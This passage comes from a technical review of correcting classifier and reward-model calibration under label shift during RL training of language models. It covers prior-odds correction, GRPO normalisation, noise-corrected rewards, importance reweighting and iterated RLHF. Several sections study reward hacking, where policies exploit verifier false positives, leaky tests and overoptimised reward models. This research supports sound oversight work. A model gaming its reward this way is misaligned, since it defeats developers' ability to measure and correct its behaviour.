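|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, labels from the old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, then EM for label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

EM was the only method in the main comparison that made the scores worse on average. It helped in a separate simulation where the researchers changed only the class proportions, reducing the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. EM therefore failed on the real tasks because it assumed label shift where that assumption did not hold. EM also started from calibrations fitted on very few labels, which would have hurt it even under label shift.

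Target labels still helped when a different model wrote the answers, and in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. In the smaller test, calibration from another domain worsened the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels improved it by the same amount.

Moving from mathematics to summarisation is a much larger change than moving between checkpoints on the same prompts, so old calibration data should be more reliable within a training run. Sixteen labels would be far too few to check a detector of rare harm, since a random sample of that size would usually contain no harmful outputs if 2% of all outputs were harmful.

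Afrin and Shihab also tried to use labels to certify that a calibration had failed. Their test compares the change in accuracy with the change in average score, allowing for sampling error. It never raised a false alarm in simulations, but with 1,024 target labels it detected only 13% of the calibrations whose error exceeded the permitted limit. With 16 labels it detected none, although using the same 16 labels to adjust the calibrations directly improved most of them.

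## Correcting probabilities, thresholds and rewards

Once a team has estimated a new base rate, it can correct the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. Under label shift, one number is enough to correct every score. The correction matters for any decision that depends on a probability, but some common training methods cancel it.

### Correcting a score

In the harmfulness example, the harmful share falls from 20% to 2%, so the prior-odds formula multiplies the odds for every output by 0.082. A score of 0.70 has odds of 2.33, which the correction reduces to 0.19, a probability of 0.16.

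The hard-problem run by Agnihotri and Kapoor would need a smaller correction. About 36% of answers were correct at calibration and 17% during training, so the factor is (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.36 ÷ 0.64), or 0.36. A score of 0.80 would become 0.59. This calculation is only an illustration and assumes label shift. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not apply the formula. They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems instead.

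The correction is easy to combine with Platt scaling, the method they used:

calibrated log odds = a × raw log odds + b

Label shift changes only b, so the team corrects b by adding the logarithm of the factor, which is −1.0 for the hard problems and −2.5 for the harmfulness example. At each checkpoint, the team should add the full correction to the original b, because adding it to an already corrected value would count part of the shift twice.

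Uncertainty about the base rate carries over to the corrected scores. With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 current outputs, the Bayesian interval for the harmful share ran from 0.2% to 4.6%, so a score of 0.70 could be corrected to anything from 0.02 to 0.31.

The formula also introduces errors when the shift is not label shift. In case B, where training rewards the verdict, 79% of accepted outputs are correct both before and after training, so the old probability is still right. The overall share of correct outputs rises from 30% to 64%. Putting these two figures into the formula would raise the probability for accepted outputs from 79% to 94%.

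### Moving a threshold

Under Elkan's rule, if missing a harmful output is k times as bad as a false alarm, the team should act when the probability of harm is at least 1 ÷ (k + 1). This threshold applies to corrected probabilities and does not depend on the base rate. A team can instead leave the scores uncorrected and move the threshold, dividing the threshold's odds by the correction factor.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold on corrected scores | Threshold on original scores, after harm falls from 20% to 2% | Threshold on original scores, after harm rises from 2% to 5% |
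|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

The last column describes a detector that the team recalibrated at 2%, before a relapse. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and the team keeps its threshold at 0.20, it ignores outputs scored between 0.09 and 0.20, which it should now act on.

If a detector returns only verdicts, the team can't adjust its threshold but can still decide whether to act on its flags. After training, when 2% of outputs are harmful, each 1,000 outputs include 49 false alarms and 2 missed harmful outputs. If a miss has a weight of 4 and a false alarm a weight of 1, acting on every flag gives a weighted error total of 57, and ignoring the detector gives 80. With these weights, ignoring the detector gives the lower total when less than about 1.4% of outputs are harmful. If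 both errors have equal weight, ignoring the detector is already better at 2%, with a total of 20 compared with 51.

### Recalibrating without target labels

The prior-odds formula assumes that the scores were calibrated on the source. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, present a method that measures calibration error on the target directly, using labelled source outputs and unlabelled current ones:

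1. Estimate the importance weight of each class, for example with RLLS.
2. Group the scores into bins.
3. For each bin, take the share of source outputs that fell into it and belonged to the class. Multiply this by the class's weight and divide by the share of current outputs in the bin. Under label shift, the result estimates how often current outputs in that bin belong to the class.
4. Compare this estimate with the scores in the bin, and average the squared differences over all current outputs.
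5. Choose the temperature that makes the average as small as possible.

In the harmfulness example, 18% of source outputs were harmful and flagged, the weight for harmful outputs is 0.1, and the detector now flags 6.7% of outputs. Step 3 gives 0.18 × 0.1 ÷ 0.067, or 27%, the same result as the prior-odds formula. The calculation does not use the original score of 0.82, so it would give 27% even if that score were badly calibrated.

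The method's weakness for a two-class detector is its last step, because a temperature can move a score towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. The score for flagged outputs has to fall from 0.82 to 0.27, which no temperature can do. The score for unflagged outputs has to fall from 0.026 to 0.002, which requires a temperature below 1, but that would raise the flagged score. Popordanoska and colleagues note that their error estimate works with any method of adjusting scores after training, so developers of two-class detectors could use it to fit Platt scaling, which includes the constant b.

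Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on images and product reviews, mostly by making the target classes equally common. The table gives each dataset's calibration error, averaged over four models. The errors are sums over classes, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No calibration | Temperature scaling on source labels | EM with bias-corrected calibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
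| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

EM was slightly better on two datasets and LaSCal on the other two. The large improvement on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, may be less useful than it looks. LaSCal chose a much higher temperature there than related methods did, and Popordanoska and colleagues suspect that a quirk of the optimisation caused this. A very high temperature gives every class a probability near 1%. When all 100 classes are equally common, such scores are well calibrated but give almost no information about any particular image.

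The error estimate needs a fair amount of data. In a two-class test on tissue images, it was too high with 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using about 4,000. The estimate also assumes label shift, so a low value does not confirm that label shift occurred.

### An audit of prior correction

Even a team that knew the new base rate exactly could have badly calibrated scores. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) measures how much error remains. The audited predictor monitors an AI agent as it tries to fix a software problem, and stops the run once it predicts the outcome with at least 95% confidence. It has two parts, called heads, one for the probability of success and one for the probability of failure.

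The data contained 4,989 runs by ten language models on the same 500 tasks. Cao repeatedly trained the predictor on nine models' runs and applied it to the tenth model's runs, then corrected its scores using the tenth model's true success rate. The calibration gap is the predictor's average score when it stops a run, minus the share of those predictions that proved right.

| Predictions | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
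|---|---|---|
| Success, all models | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Failure, all models | 0.106 | 0.042 |
| Failure, without Gemini 3 Pro | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Success, GPT-5 mini | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| Failure, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Failure, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

The correction reduces the pooled gap for failure predictions by 60%, all because of one unusual model, Gemini 3 Pro. Every Gemini 3 Pro run in the test data succeeded, so all 25 failure predictions for it were wrong. With a true failure rate of zero, the formula sets every probability of failure to zero, which removes the error completely. The third row follows from Cao's counts. For the other 332 predictions, the correction makes the average gap slightly larger.

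The change in base rate explains only part of the predictor's overconfidence on GPT-5 mini. The predictor stopped these runs at an average predicted success probability of 0.97, but only 78% succeeded. Its predicted odds were therefore about nine times too high, and the change in base rate accounts for a factor of roughly 2.5.

Most models had much smaller errors. When Cao used one predictor to score two unseen models, their corrected gaps typically differed by only 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure. The large errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted across different training sets and halves of the tasks, but were not confirmed on a second benchmark. The ten separate models also probably differ from one another more than successive checkpoints of one policy do.

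### Why group normalisation cancels a correction

With two classes, the correction preserves the ranking of outputs, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same, but with three or more classes the ranking can change. Suppose output A has a 50% chance of being harmful and a 50% chance of being borderline, while output B has a 40% chance of being harmful and a 60% chance of being harmless. If borderline outputs become four times as common relative to the other classes, A's probability of being harmful falls to 20%, while B's stays at 40%.

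GRPO goes further than ranking, because it uses the sizes of the rewards. From the rewards in a group, it calculates each output's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that output more or less probable:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that the reward is a verdict v, equal to 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones. If errors are random within each class, a team can correct the verdict for the classifier's error rates:

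corrected reward = (v − false-positive rate) ÷ J

On average, this gives 0 for an incorrect output and 1 for a correct one. Within a group, however, the correction has no effect:

1. The mean of the corrected rewards is (mean of v − false-positive rate) ÷ J.
2. Subtracting it from each corrected reward leaves (v − mean of v) ÷ J, so the false-positive rate has gone.
3. The standard deviation of the corrected rewards is the standard deviation of v divided by J.
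4. Dividing step 2 by step 3 removes J and leaves the original advantage.

If the classifier accepts two of eight outputs, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have an advantage of −0.58. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.125 and −0.125, but the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58.

The same cancellation removes the effect of the prior correction. In the harmfulness example, a team might reduce the penalty for each flagged output from 1 to the corrected probability of harm, 0.27, to allow for false positives. This would not change the advantages in GRPO, because when a group's rewards take only two values, the advantages depend on which outputs get the higher value and not on the size of the difference. In a group of eight harmless outputs, the detector flags at least one about 34% of the time if its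 errors are independent. If it flags exactly one, that output has an advantage of −2.65, however small the penalty.

With graded scores, the prior-odds formula changes high, middle and low probabilities by different amounts, so their relative distances change. Suppose three answers to one prompt score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. After the hard-problem correction, the scores are 0.77, 0.27 and 0.04, and the advantages are 1.35, −0.30 and −1.05, so training would discourage the middle answer instead of leaving it alone. If the reward is the log odds instead of the probability, the correction adds the same constant to every reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

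### What errors still do to the update

Cancelling the correction does not cancel the errors themselves. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive what random errors do to the expected update. Subtracting the group mean removes the false-positive rate, but the difference between correct and incorrect outputs shrinks by a factor of J. Dividing by the standard deviation then uses the spread of the verdicts, when the spread of the true labels would be right. Compared with exact rewards, the update is multiplied by

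J × (standard deviation of the true labels ÷ standard deviation of the verdicts)

This factor equals the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It depends on the base rate, so label shift can weaken training even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the harmfulness example, if every prompt had the average rate of harm, the factor would be 0.82 when 20% of outputs are harmful and 0.48 when 2% are. The factor falls because false positives cause most of the variation in the verdicts when harm is rare.

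The formula may also explain a finding by Rad and colleagues, who report that a high false-positive rate often does more damage than a high false-negative rate at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. If 10% of answers are correct, the factor is 0.19 for a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.6, but 0.27 for a sensitivity of 0.4 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The order reverses when 90% of answers are correct, so false positives should be worse mainly on hard tasks.

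Dr. GRPO, a variant that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Random errors then multiply the expected update by J, whatever the base rate. Dividing the rewards by J restores the update's original size, so the correction no longer cancels out.

### Where corrections still matter

Corrections matter whenever a team adds rewards together. Suppose an exact checker rewards a policy for completing a task, and a detector with a J of 0.5 rewards it for being harmless. On average, the detector's reward separates harmful from harmless outputs by only half the intended amount. Dividing that reward by J before adding it to the checker's restores the intended balance. Normalising the total does not undo this correction, but normalising each reward separately before adding them would.

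In their run on hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor combined the probability r that an answer was correct with partial credit for the share of its steps that came before the first mistake:

reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

Suppose answer A scores 0.80 with progress of 0.1, and answer B scores 0.70 with progress of 0.6. Their rewards are 0.81 and 0.79, so A has the higher reward. The prior-odds correction reduces the scores to 0.59 and 0.46, and the rewards become 0.61 and 0.62. B now has the higher reward, although the correction kept the scores in the same order.

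The correction can also change how answers to different prompts rank against each other, because training may shift the base rate more on some prompts than on others. In the earlier GRPO example, one update multiplied the odds of success by 7.4 on an easier prompt and by 28 on a harder one. If the classifier's scores were calibrated separately on each prompt, the correction raises a score of 0.60 on the easier prompt to 0.92 and a score of 0.35 on the harder one to 0.94. A data filter that keeps the highest-scoring answers across all prompts would therefore keep different answers after the correction, even though the order within each prompt stays the same.

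Reports of training progress need correcting even if the training itself does not. In the study that Gupta and Joshi describe, faulty programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.20, so the reward was a misleading measure of progress.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to correct training for a verifier's errors. One of its examples is a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key says 1/3.

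Their backward correction adjusts the reward using the formula above. It needs both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small. With a false-positive rate of 0.5 and a J of 0.1, an accepted output earns 5 and a rejected one earns −5. The rewards are right on average, but a single mistaken verdict has a large effect.

The forward correction changes the weight of each output in the update, and needs only the false-negative rate. It can, for example, give accepted outputs a weight equal to the false-negative rate and rejected outputs a weight of minus the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 0.70 and the false-positive rate is 0.02, accepted outputs get a weight of 0.30 and rejected outputs get −0.70. The average weight is then 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0 for a correct output, and 0.02 × 0.30 − 0.98 × 0.70 = −0.68, or −J, for an incorrect one. Training therefore lowers the probability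 of incorrect outputs and, on average, changes the probability of correct ones only through rescaling.

These weights are the verdict minus the sensitivity, so subtracting the group mean would cancel this correction too. Gupta and Joshi note that this is why Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after normalising the group. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck about 10% of the outputs that the rule-based checker rejects. The estimate can therefore be updated as the policy changes.

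Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues correct the reward and also replace the divisor in GRPO. They divide by an estimate of how much the true labels vary within the group, calculated from the verdicts and the known error rates. In a small group this estimate can be negative, for example when the classifier accepts fewer outputs than its false-positive rate alone would predict. They then use a small positive constant instead, and its value determines how large an update that group receives.

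El Mansouri and colleagues' correction uses one pair of error rates, so for Dr. GRPO it divides every advantage by the same J. In the earlier example with random errors, β was 0.5 and J was 0.8, and the errors lowered the ideal share of correct outputs from 76% to 68%. Dividing the rewards by 0.8 restores 76%, but so does lowering β to 0.4 instead. Mistakes in the estimated error rates also change only the size of the update. Separate rates for easy and hard prompts could also correct how much each group influences training. In the earlier example with two difficulty levels, J was 0.93 on easy prompts and 0.55 on hard ones, so hard prompts had too little influence. El Mansouri and colleagues leave such rates for future work.

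They tested the method by training small models on school mathematics with two existing reward models, whose scores they converted to verdicts. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong models suggests that real mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers, so the measured false-positive rates of 2% and 22% could be too low.

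With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points across four combinations of policy and reward model. On programming tasks, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. With ordinary GRPO, the full method produced gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points.

In one control experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary normalisation, which makes the update algebraically identical to uncorrected GRPO. Accuracy was nevertheless 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. They interpret the fall as confirmation that the new divisor is necessary. Since the updates are identical, variation between runs or a detail of the implementation is a better explanation, and the effect of either could be as large as the method's gains with GRPO.

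In their tests with artificial errors, the correction helped in every setting. In three of the five settings for one model, the corrected policy beat a policy trained on exact rewards by 3 to 5 points, which is also puzzling because the theory predicts only that the two should match. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the researchers trained without clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected policy's accuracy by about 6 points, so part of the correction's benefit may depend on training without it.

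### When errors follow the policy's own mistakes

All these corrections assume that errors are random within each class. Rad and colleagues show that, when J is positive, such errors leave the expected update pointing in the right direction even without correction. The corrections do not remove errors that consistently reward the wrong answer, which are more dangerous.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced the answer key for half of a set of mathematics problems with wrong answers from the policy's own base model, then applied Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true error rates. The correction performed about as well as plain GRPO. None of the five modified algorithms they tried beat GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO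 trained on correct keys.

The checker's error rates differ completely between prompts with correct keys and prompts with wrong ones. Suppose that on a prompt with a wrong key, 20% of the policy's answers are correct and 40% match the key. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the incorrect ones, so J is −0.5. On a prompt with a correct key, J is 1. A correction based on the average error rates treats both prompts alike, so training continues to reinforce the wrong answer on the first one. To fix this, the team would have to know which keys were wrong. The policy also readily produces these wrong answers, because they were already among its likely answers. In a run where every key was wrong, its average reward was 149% higher than in a run with correct keys.

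Human mistakes caused the same problem. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Policies trained on the original examples with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than policies trained on the repaired ones. For one large model, training with the correction did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

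*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) gives a related reason for doubt. Standard methods for noisy labels estimate how often each true class is mislabeled as each other class, but an open-ended problem has no fixed list of possible wrong answers. Reducing every answer to correct or incorrect avoids that difficulty, but it hides the prompt differences that caused the correction to fail in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

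Averages can hide such differences even when training appears healthy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some wrong programs. The effect of these errors on held-out performance stayed within the limit the researchers had set in advance, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify beforehand by examining the tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in one such study removed about half of the undeserved reward, which a correction based on a single pair of error rates could not have done. They also report that nobody has tested the corrections proposed by Cai and colleagues or by El Mansouri and colleagues against false positives that a policy learns to exploit.

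## Reweighting or retraining the classifier

When a policy has learned to exploit a classifier's errors, adjusting for average error rates does not fix those errors, so developers have to change the classifier itself. Reweighting the old labelled outputs and refitting the classifier on them takes the least work and needs no new labels. Adapting the classifier to the current policy's outputs also needs no new labels. Retraining it on newly labelled outputs takes the most work.

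### Giving old labels new weights

A weighted refit counts each old example in proportion to its importance weight, so that the old outputs represent the current ones. Under label shift, every output in a class has the same weight. In the harmfulness example, the weights are 0.1 for harmful outputs and 1.225 for harmless ones. Refitting with these weights is meant to produce the same probabilities as the prior-odds formula. It is worth the extra work mainly when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data, because the weights then determine which outputs it fits best. But class weights don't change the mix of outputs within each class, so they cannot correct for changes in error rates.

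If developers still have the policy that generated the old outputs, they can weight each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy. These weights depend on the whole output and are correct for any change in the policy, as long as the prompts and the labelling rule stay the same.

In case B, where training rewards outputs the classifier accepts, accepted outputs get a weight of 2.33 and rejected ones 0.32. Recalculating the false-positive rate on the old labels with these weights gives 0.45, the true rate after training, so the team would discover the damage without labelling anything new.

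### Why the weights fail on long outputs

Uneven weights waste data. The effective sample size measures how much is left:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In case B, it is 52% of the original sample. That example is unusually favourable because the weights take only two values. Real training changes the probability of nearly every token, and an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens.

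Suppose training raises or lowers each token's probability by about 10%, independently of the others. The logarithm of a preference pair's weight then has a variance of 0.01 times the total number of tokens in the two responses. If the log weights are normally distributed, the effective sample size is exp(−variance) times the actual sample size.

| Tokens in each response | Variance of the log weight | Effective comparisons out of 10,000 |
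|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 6,700 |
| 100 | 2 | 1,350 |
| 200 | 4 | 180 |
| 300 | 6 | 25 |

A detector that scores one output at a time does better than one that scores pairs, because its weights cover half as many tokens. With 300-token outputs, 10,000 labelled outputs would have an effective sample size of about 500. But the answers in one of Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs averaged more than 1,000 tokens by the end, and for pairs of answers that long, the effective sample size would be about two per billion labelled pairs.

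A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. At 300 tokens, a power of 0.34 would keep the effective sample size at about half the number of comparisons, but the flattened weights would only partly correct the refitted classifier for the change in the policy.

Reweighting also cannot supply kinds of output that the old sample lacks. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the weights always exist in theory. But suppose a phrase that the reward model overrates appeared in one response per million at the start and now appears in 10%. A set of 10,000 comparisons from the start contains 20,000 responses, so the phrase has only a 2% chance of appearing in the set. If it did appear, that one response would have a weight of about 100,000 and dominate the fit.

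### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses these weights in a training method. An imperfect reward model has a different best fit for each policy, so after the first update it generally pushes the policy in a slightly wrong direction. Even unlimited data and training may then fail to produce the best policy.

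The weight of a pair is the new policy's probability of writing both responses, divided by the old policy's.

The paper proves that a reward model refitted with these weights approaches the best fit for the current policy. With N comparisons and a probability of at least 1 − δ, its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by no more than

4 × W × R + W × C × √[(2 ÷ N) × ln(2 ÷ δ)]

Here W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. R measures how flexible the reward model is, and it shrinks as N grows. W multiplies both terms, so large weights weaken the guarantee. If R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for many models, a largest weight of 10 requires 100 times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

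Refitting after every update would take too long, so the researchers work in stages:

1. Fit a reward model on comparisons from the starting policy, and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate the weight of each old comparison under the current policy, and refit the reward model.
3. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, because the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.
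4. Reset the parts of the training algorithm that depend on the old reward, and train for another 100,000 samples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as needed.

A larger reward model, instead of human labellers, labelled the comparisons and judged how often the trained policy's responses beat reference responses. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for every policy except the largest, which used GRPO.

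| Task and policy | Baseline | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the other rows use one seed each. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a poor baseline, since direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a reward model, reached 64.8%. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the larger reward model as labeler and judge, three stages raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Two refits added 104 minutes to a run that otherwise took 549 minutes.

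These gains are impressive, but the weights probably explain little of them. To control the variance, the researchers used

[new probability ÷ (0.9 × old probability + 0.1 × new probability)]^0.001

where each probability is for the whole pair. The ratio in brackets can never exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 1.0023. A pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.9. The refitted reward model therefore learns from almost the same data as an unweighted one.

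An ablation with a single seed suggests that most of the improvement came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from reweighting. PPO alone won 59.6% of comparisons, and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Moving only the reference point, with the original reward model kept, gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining gain could come from the weights, or from using a newly trained reward model whose particular errors the policy has not yet learned to exploit. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the ablations do not include this test. Stronger weights did not consistently help, as powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0–74.4% with no clear trend.

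The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model, where the researchers used them without flattening. The first reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved away from its starting point, and ordinary PPO stopped improving. Reweighting restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum within three stages.

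For language models, unflattened weights are most promising when outputs are short or the policy has barely moved. Developers can calculate the effective sample size before refitting to check whether enough data remains. They also need the old policy's probability for every labelled response, which may be unavailable if people or other companies' models wrote the responses.

### Adapting to unlabelled outputs

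Reweighting uses the current policy only to calculate probabilities. Another approach trains the reward model on the policy's new outputs as well, without labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, present a method of this kind called DIAL. They add two output layers to one language model. The first predicts rewards from labelled source comparisons. The second, called the critic, learns to give source outputs higher scores than target outputs. The language model and its reward layer minimise

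preference loss on the source + λ × (average critic score on the source − average critic score on the target)

while the critic tries to make the difference in brackets as large as possible. A penalty stops the critic's scores from changing too steeply. The largest difference it can then achieve approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The language model responds by changing its embeddings until source and target outputs look alike, so a reward rule learned on the source should carry over.

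Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound:

error on the target ≤ error on the source + (K ÷ 2) × Wasserstein distance

K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar outputs. The distance in the theorem is between the outputs themselves, but training shrinks the distance between their embeddings. The source and target embeddings can overlap perfectly even if good target outputs are embedded among bad source outputs.

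A changed base rate can force this mistake. Suppose half of the source responses are good and half are bad, and the embeddings separate them perfectly. If 90% of the current policy's responses are good, matching the two distributions exactly requires half of the current responses to look like bad source responses. Only 10% are bad, so at least 40% of all current responses would be good ones that the reward model treats as bad. Developers could reduce this risk by first weighting the source classes to match the estimated new base rate. A small λ, such as the 0.01 that Wu and Choudhury used, also helps by allowing an imperfect match.

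The researchers tested continual adaptation on 227 borderline prompts, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. The policy, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, had to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. After each of 20 rounds of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to these responses. Across three seeds, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained against a frozen reward model. The adapted runs used a different learning-rate schedule for stability, but the same schedule did not help the baseline.

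The experiment is encouraging, but it was small and the right behaviour was unusually clear. In another test, the task was to find the odd one out in a list of foods. A reward model trained on one category tended to learn the rule "choose whatever is not from this category", which fails elsewhere. DIAL raised average accuracy on new categories from 32% to 56% (random guessing would give 20%). Wu and Choudhury warn that the method can also find shortcuts, matching source and target embeddings without learning the intended rule.

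Teams that use someone else's reward model may be unable to retrain it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes changing only how the policy learns from the reward. Its method needs outputs from the current policy and the parameters of the reward model's final layer, but none of the reward model's training data.

### Collecting new labels in rounds

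New labels are the most direct remedy, because they show how people judge the policy's current outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep updating their preference data, prompts and reward models. Llama 2's weekly batches of comparisons were an early example.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how best to do this. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one in place of human labelers. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices and optimized a policy against it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

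The first-round policy improved initially, but its true reward collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. Later rounds avoided this collapse, and the gap between the small reward model's scores and the true reward narrowed. These divergences are far too large for importance weights to correct, since pairs of 100-token responses in the table above lose most of their effective sample size at a divergence of only 0.5 per response.

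Wolf and colleagues tested three ways to use comparisons from different rounds. Training on all of them worked better than training on only the latest ones or on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. This result doesn't isolate the value of older data, because by the fourth round the full set was four times as large as the other two sets. There is still good reason to keep the older data, because a policy that restarts from the beginning produces kinds of output during training that appear only in that data.

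The results for the latest comparisons alone are more informative about freshness because each of those reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the first one. The policies still avoided the collapse, so fresh comparisons were more useful than the same number of old ones, although this configuration had only four seeds.

Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less than combining the data. Averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as training on all the data, but scoring each response with several models makes training slower.

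The choice of starting policy for each round also mattered:

| Starting point for each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned policy | Most reliable, but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds |
| The previous round's final policy | Often failed to recover once it had exploited a reward model |
| A mixture of the previous round's starting and final parameters | Improved steadily, but did not rescue the worst runs |

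A new reward model may not undo the damage from an old one, because a policy that has collapsed onto a narrow set of outputs may no longer produce the better responses that the new model would reward. Developers should either stop each training round before the policy collapses, so that they can continue from it, or return to an earlier checkpoint.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also explain why the process may never converge, even with more rounds. Ideally, it reaches a reward model that stays the same when refitted on the outputs it leads to. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the reward model produce only small changes in the outputs. Reinforcement learning can break the second condition, because a slight change in the reward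 can make a very different response the best one.

### Updating the policy and the reward model together

Developers can update the reward model and the policy after every batch of labels instead of retraining them in separate rounds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). For each batch of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 responses per prompt. The labeler compares two of the responses for each prompt, and the reward model learns from the choices and then trains the policy.

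Adding 100 small networks to the reward model's final layer improved the choice of pairs. The networks give slightly different predictions, and the method selects the pair on which they disagree most. This avoids using labels on responses that differ only in wording.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method performed as well as the usual method did with 200,000 comparisons of outputs from the starting policy. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the usual method. The researchers project that a million comparisons could be as effective as a billion with the usual method, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

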